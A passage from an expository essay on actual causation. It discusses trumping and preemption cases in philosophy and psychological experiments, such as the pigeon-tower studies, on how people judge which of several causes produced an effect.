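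Alternatively, the safe may store both commands and compare their times only at midnight. Until then the two processes differ only in when they began, and if the comparison failed to run, both commands would lock the safe. Trumping would require B's process to reach the effect on time and be sufficient for it, yet not cause it. Bernstein sees no reason to believe in such a process and thinks the case has the structure of overdetermination. If B's command changed the effect in any way, for example by making the safe beep as it locked, it would be a cause of the effect as it actually occurred.

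Since people feel that A's command has a better claim, Bernstein calls the late version asymmetric overdetermination. A's command makes the actual contribution, and B's would have made it if A's had been absent. Bernstein counts both as causes, though B's is "a funny sort of cause". In another example, Suzy requests the last place on a course at 6 a.m., Billy requests it at noon, and the computer gives it to Suzy at midnight. Bernstein thinks Billy's request did not have the same status as Suzy's but was still relevant to the course being full.

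The argument about the early version is convincing and probably covers the original story about the corporal. Bernstein points out that soldiers who can see both officers know beforehand that only the major's order will matter if the major speaks. To construct a late version, Bernstein puts the officers out of sight, so that the soldiers must hear both orders before deciding which to obey.

The late version is harder to settle. If we give the result of the comparison at midnight its own node, the definitions count only A's command as a cause, as they do when the safe decides early. Bernstein treats the two versions differently because nothing blocks B's process before the last step. But in late preemption, too, the backup loses its chance only when the effect occurs. The remaining difference is that Billy's rock arrives too late and B's command doesn't, and it isn't obvious why this should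 make B's command a cause. The course is an even weaker example, because we can tell from the class list whose request filled the place. Billy's request did nothing to put Suzy on the list, and the course was full because she was on it.

### Laws that need no mechanism

The safe has a circuit and the corporal has a brain, so someone could in principle find out how each selects between competing inputs. If the magicians' law is a basic law, though, it has no underlying mechanism to examine. Bernstein applies the same two readings by treating the spells as processes. The case is early preemption if Merlin's spell disables Morgana's at six, and asymmetric overdetermination if the outcome depends on a comparison of the spells at midnight. Bernstein also finds it implausible that a law of nature would select between processes only after they had finished.

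But the story as Schaffer tells it has no processes to disable or compare. The law itself gives the first spell priority, and for Schaffer this is enough to make Merlin's spell the cause. Halpern and Pearl can reproduce the verdict by adding nodes for whether each spell was effective, like the nodes for whether each rock hit the bottle. We can check the rock nodes against a film of the bottle, but if the law is basic, we could check the spell nodes only against the law itself.

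Under one law, the enchantment matches the first spell of the day. Under a second, clumsier law, it matches the last spell if all the day's spells are of the same kind, and otherwise it matches the first. The two laws give the same result for every possible combination of spells, so no experiment with spells could distinguish them. But Merlin and Morgana both cast frog spells, and hers was the last, so Merlin's spell seems to be the cause under the first law and Morgana's under the second.

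Whether there is a fact about who turned the prince into a frog therefore depends on what laws are. If a law only summarizes what happens and would happen in each case, the two wordings state the same law, and neither magician has a better claim to be the cause. Someone who holds this view can still prefer the simpler wording as a description of the world, but that preference is no reason to think one spell rather than the other caused the change. If laws are more than the patterns they produce, the two wordings could state different laws, and Merlin's spell could be the cause in one world and Morgana's in another, although the same things happen in both.

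This second view is close to Tooley's, which Schaffer rejected when discussing spells that work only by chance. His position has more support in trumping cases, because the law determines what would have happened if the spells had conflicted. But the clumsier law implies the same outcome for every conflict, so those outcomes alone can't make Merlin's spell the cause.

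## How people judge which cause acted

The verdicts on Suzy's throw, the major's order and Merlin's spell are all based on what most people would say. Psychologists have given participants stories like these, and the answers varied more than the philosophical debate suggests.

Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), in *Time and Singular Causation*, report mixed results for symmetric overdetermination. In some studies people judged both events highly causal, and in others they judged such events less causal than the causes in preemption cases.

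*The Meaning of Cause and Prevent* (Walsh and Sloman, 2011) reports six experiments comparing two kinds of theory. In the first, A causes B if whether A happens makes a difference to whether B happens. In the second, something has to pass from A to B. If you hold Suzy's arm and the bottle doesn't break, you have made a difference to the bottle, but nothing has passed from your hand to it. *Cause and Burn* cites the article among studies that seem to favour the view that ordinary people use "cause" for the second kind of relation, called production.

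Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, argues that intentions and functions influence these judgements as well as mechanisms. Thanawala and Erb (2024) challenged that account with evidence that the order of events also matters. Suppose a child throws a ball at a window, and a passer-by stumbles and knocks aside somebody who is shielding it. People are more inclined to call the stumble a cause of the broken window if the shielding began before the throw. Skow made a similar distinction between two stories that share a neuron diagram, so a model that predicts people's judgements has to include the order of events.

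### A formula without an order

Suppose we know that both children threw and that the bottle shattered, but not whose rock broke it. Cheng and Novick proposed a formula for such cases in 2005. It uses only the strength of each cause, which is the probability that the cause would produce the effect by itself. With wC for the strength of the cause we are asking about and wA for the strength of its rival,

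Probability that C caused E = wC / (wC + wA − wC × wA)

The denominator is the noisy-OR probability of the effect when both causes are present. The formula therefore gives the proportion of shatterings in which C was strong enough to produce the effect. If each rock has a 0.9 chance of hitting, the result is 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.909, for both Suzy's throw and Billy's. This is correct if the rocks arrive together, because both can then hit. If Suzy's arrives first, it is correct for her throw but far too high for Billy's. If both children have perfect aim, the formula gives 1 for each throw, whatever the order.

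Stephan and Waldmann (2018), in *Preemption in Singular Causation Judgments*, corrected this by subtracting the cases in which the rival got there first:

Probability that C caused E = wC × (1 − wA × α) / (wC + wA − wC × wA)

Among occasions on which both causes would have been strong enough, the new term α is the proportion on which the rival preempts C. If Suzy's rock always arrives first, α is 1 for Billy's throw and 0 for hers. The formula then gives 0.091 for Billy's throw and 0.909 for Suzy's, the same as the refined network. When ties are impossible, the two probabilities add up to 1. Under Cheng and Novick's formula they add up to 1.82 here, because occasions on which both rocks would have been strong enough count twice, once for each child.

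The 2018 experiments used a story in which the rival plausibly always came first, so α was 1, and the results supported the new formula. But the 2018 paper didn't explain how people could work out α. Stephan's *Answering Causal Queries About Singular Cases* argues that Cheng and Novick's formula wrongly treats the causal strengths as known exactly. It builds in people's uncertainty about the strengths and whether the causal links exist at all.

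### Where the missing number comes from

In 2020 Stephan and colleagues calculated α from two kinds of information, the times at which the causes occurred and their latencies. This is a race between causes, but the causes need not act at a constant rate. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw a latency for each cause at random from the range of latencies it has shown in the past.
2. Add the rival's head start or delay to its latency.
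3. Repeat many times and count how often the rival finishes first. That proportion is α.

If the latencies never vary, α is 0 or 1. If they vary, Stephan and colleagues describe them with gamma distributions. The rock's ten-stage flight time also has a gamma distribution.

In their example, each child hits half the time and Billy's rocks usually fly faster. If the two throw together, Suzy's rock would arrive first only 5% of the time, so α is 0.05 for Billy's throw, and the probability that he broke the bottle is 0.65. If Suzy throws 0.55 seconds before him, α rises to 0.20, but the probability falls only to 0.60. The order matters little when their aim is poor, because preemption is possible only in the quarter of rounds where both rocks would have hit.

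### Two towers and their pigeons

Stephan and colleagues tested the model in four online experiments with 1,128 participants in all. In the story, a medieval kingdom has two watchtowers. When a tower's crew sees barbarians, it sends a pigeon to the palace, and the first pigeon to arrive sets off an alarm. Participants watched animations showing how long each tower's pigeons took to fly. They then read that on one occasion both towers had sent a pigeon and the alarm had gone off. They rated how strongly they believed a particular tower caused the alarm, on a scale from "definitely not" (0) to "definitely" (1).

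The first experiment had 384 participants. The pigeons never got lost, so Cheng and Novick's formula gives 1 for both towers. Participants also learned how quickly each tower reacted to the barbarians. The times below give the sending time and then the flight time, in seconds.

| What differed | Tower whose pigeon arrives first | Other tower | Mean rating, first tower | Mean rating, other tower |
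|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending time only | 0.8 + 0.8 | 1.6 + 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Flight time only | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Both, with the faster pigeon winning | 1.6 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Both, with the earlier pigeon winning | 0.8 + 1.6 | 2.4 + 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

In every row, people gave higher ratings to the tower whose pigeon would have arrived first. The last two rows matter most. Looking only at flight times gives the right preference in the third row and the wrong one in the fourth, and looking only at sending times does the reverse. No mixture of these two strategies gives the right preference in both rows, so at least some participants must have added the two times. Others may not have, since the ratings differ much less in these rows than in the first two. Stephan and colleagues suggest that the differences are smaller because the sums were harder,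 the times were harder to remember, and a gap of 0.8 seconds seems shorter when the total times are longer.

In the second experiment, flight times varied from pigeon to pigeon and the towers sent their pigeons together. Each of the 200 participants saw thirteen pigeons from each tower. The five conditions ranged from a tower whose pigeons almost always won to one whose pigeons almost always lost. The average ratings fell steadily across them, from 0.91 to 0.69, 0.54, 0.37 and 0.11. If people had compared only the average flight times, they would have been sure of the answer in every condition except the middle one, where the averages were equal. So they seem to have noticed how much the flight times overlapped. The model's predictions correlate at 0.99 with the five average ratings, but any rule whose predictions fall steadily across the conditions would also do well. The slower pigeons'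 flight times also varied more, so we can't tell how much the differences in speed and variability each contributed.

The last two experiments tested the combination of strength and time. Some pigeons now got lost, and the two towers were equally reliable. The third experiment had 160 participants. The fourth, with 384, was a preregistered replication that used a larger difference in reliability. In both, the pigeons from the faster tower won about 99% of the races. Putting these figures into the two formulas gives:

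| Chance that each tower's pigeon arrives | Tower in the question | Cheng and Novick | With α | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Slower | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | Slower | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.83 | Faster | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | Faster | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.93 | Slower | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | Slower | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.93 | Faster | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
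| 0.40 | Faster | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The rows for the slower tower show how the formulas differ. Under Cheng and Novick's formula, a more reliable tower is always a likelier cause. But when both towers are reliable, the slower one rarely sets off the alarm, because the faster pigeon nearly always arrives. When both are unreliable, the faster pigeon often gets lost, so the slower one has more chances to set off the alarm. In both experiments, people rated the slower tower as a likelier cause when both towers were unreliable. The differences were smaller than the formula with α predicts, mainly because ratings for reliable towers were less extreme than predicted.

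One reason may be that participants misjudged the race. In the fourth experiment, Stephan and colleagues asked which of two pigeons would arrive first if both towers sent one at the same moment. On average, participants put the faster pigeon's chance at 0.88 when the towers were reliable and 0.76 when they weren't, though the true chance was the same in both cases. Calculating α from these answers improves the overall fit. The predictions for the reliable towers become 0.17 and 0.83, much closer to the ratings of 0.23 and 0.81. For the unreliable towers they become 0.43 and 0.57, which fit the ratings slightly worse than before.

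Participants in these experiments never learned when the alarm went off, and the formula doesn't include that information. But the timing can matter a great deal, as in the race where an effect before time 1 had to come from A. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a painkiller that works nine times in ten, usually after twenty minutes. If the pain stops only after two hours, the drug probably wasn't the cause. A network of event times can handle this case.

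The mechanism can affect both how likely a cause is to produce its effect and how quickly it does so. A bullet in the heart is more likely to kill than one that misses every organ, and it also kills faster, which leaves less time for an earlier poisoning to kill the victim. Stephan and colleagues proposed adding intermediate nodes to the model for such cases, and Stephan and Waldmann (2022) returned to the subject in *The role of mechanism knowledge in singular causation judgments*.

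### Learning the links from the timing

People also use latency to work out which causal links exist. Stephan and colleagues describe an experiment by Buehner and McGregor in which marbles rolled down a hidden track and switched on a light. A quick response usually makes people more confident that one event caused another, but it made participants less confident when they had learned that the track was shallow and the marbles slow. Lagnado and Speekenbrink found that long delays lowered judgements of a cause's strength only when other possible causes were likely to occur during the wait, as one would expect if people take preemption into account.

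Those experiments concerned causes that produce effects. In *What you didn’t see*, Gong and Bramley added causes that block them. Sixty people watched eighteen clips, each twenty seconds long, of a device with two control lights and a target light. The target came on by itself about every five seconds. A control light could have one of three relations to the target:

- A generative control made the target come on once more, about 1.5 seconds later.
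- A preventative control kept the target off for about three seconds.
- An unconnected control did nothing.

The target had to come on by itself because otherwise there would have been nothing to prevent. Preventive power is undefined for the same reason when the effect never occurs.

Participants identified 73% of the links correctly, where guessing would give 33%. They did best on generative links (80%), then preventative ones (76%), and worst on pairs with no link (62%). They got both of a device's links right 56% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. They seldom confused the two kinds of real link, mistaking a preventative one for a generative one 5% of the time and the reverse 7% of the time. More often, they saw a link where there was none or missed one that was there.

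Gong and Bramley compared these answers with an ideal learner, which identified 97% of the links. For each possible device, the learner goes through every way the particular flashes could have caused one another and adds up the probabilities. If a generative control came on and no extra flash followed, it allows for the possibility that something blocked the flash or that the clip ended too soon. It therefore has to consider the actual causes of single events to learn the general arrows.

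A simpler method fitted most participants' answers better. It uses two cues: how long after a control light the target next comes on, and how many times the target comes on before another control light does. A short wait suggests a generative link and a long one a preventative link. People can use these cues without deciding which flash caused which, so their success in learning from timing doesn't show that they represent anything like a full network of events.

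Even without timing information, whether a link is generative or inhibitory affects how people reason. Rehder and Davis taught 72 students about a common cause with two effects, such as low interest rates that influence both trade deficits and retirement savings. Under the Markov condition, the two effects are independent once the interest rate is known, but the students didn't treat them that way. If both links were generative, they thought one effect more likely when the other was present. If one was generative and the other inhibitory, they generally thought it less likely. If both were inhibitory, they again thought it more likely, but the error was smaller.

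Rehder and Davis explain this with a model in which people imagine a few complete cases, starting from a typical one. With two generative links, the typical cases have everything present or everything absent. With one generative and one preventive link, the two effects take opposite values in every typical case. People who stop after a few cases have too many typical ones in their sample, so they see a correlation that isn't there. A network with the right probability table but no distinction between generative and preventive links would not predict these errors.

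### What such evidence can settle

The pigeon experiments are strong evidence that a model of how people judge causes should include order and latency. A coarse network with strengths on its arrows gives the same answer for the faster and the slower tower, but people judge them differently. Adding nodes for event times to an ordinary network easily supplies the missing information, so no new formalism is needed. The results don't show that people calculate α by imagining thousands of races.

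It is much less clear that the experiments show what causation is. Participants knew that the alarm goes off the moment a pigeon arrives, but they were uncertain which pigeon arrived first, and their ratings show how they dealt with that uncertainty. A participant who had confidently chosen the faster tower would presumably change the answer if a witness reported seeing the slower tower's pigeon land first. The model assumes that the first arrival is the cause, as do nearly all the definitions of actual cause when they use a suitable network, so the data can't show which of those definitions is right.

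People also make mistakes. The students' errors about interest rates are no reason to give up the Markov condition. Gong and Bramley could score their participants only because questions about the devices had correct answers regardless of anyone's opinion.

A defender of such surveys could reply that there is no comparable set of correct answers for checking definitions of actual cause. In the story of the corporal who hears two orders to charge, people can be told every fact about the orders, the ranks and the charge, and may still disagree about whether the sergeant was a cause. Writers on causation often defend a definition by saying that it agrees with most people's intuitions, and a survey can show that claim to be false.

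A definition of cause can be good even if a survey shows that it departs from common usage. Halpern asks only that a definition be useful, and a court or an engineer may need a stricter notion than the everyday one. A majority verdict also doesn't show what people in the minority were thinking. They may share the majority's idea of a cause but have misread the story, or they may use "cause" to mean making a difference while the majority uses it to mean production. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the same people give the minority answer across different stories.
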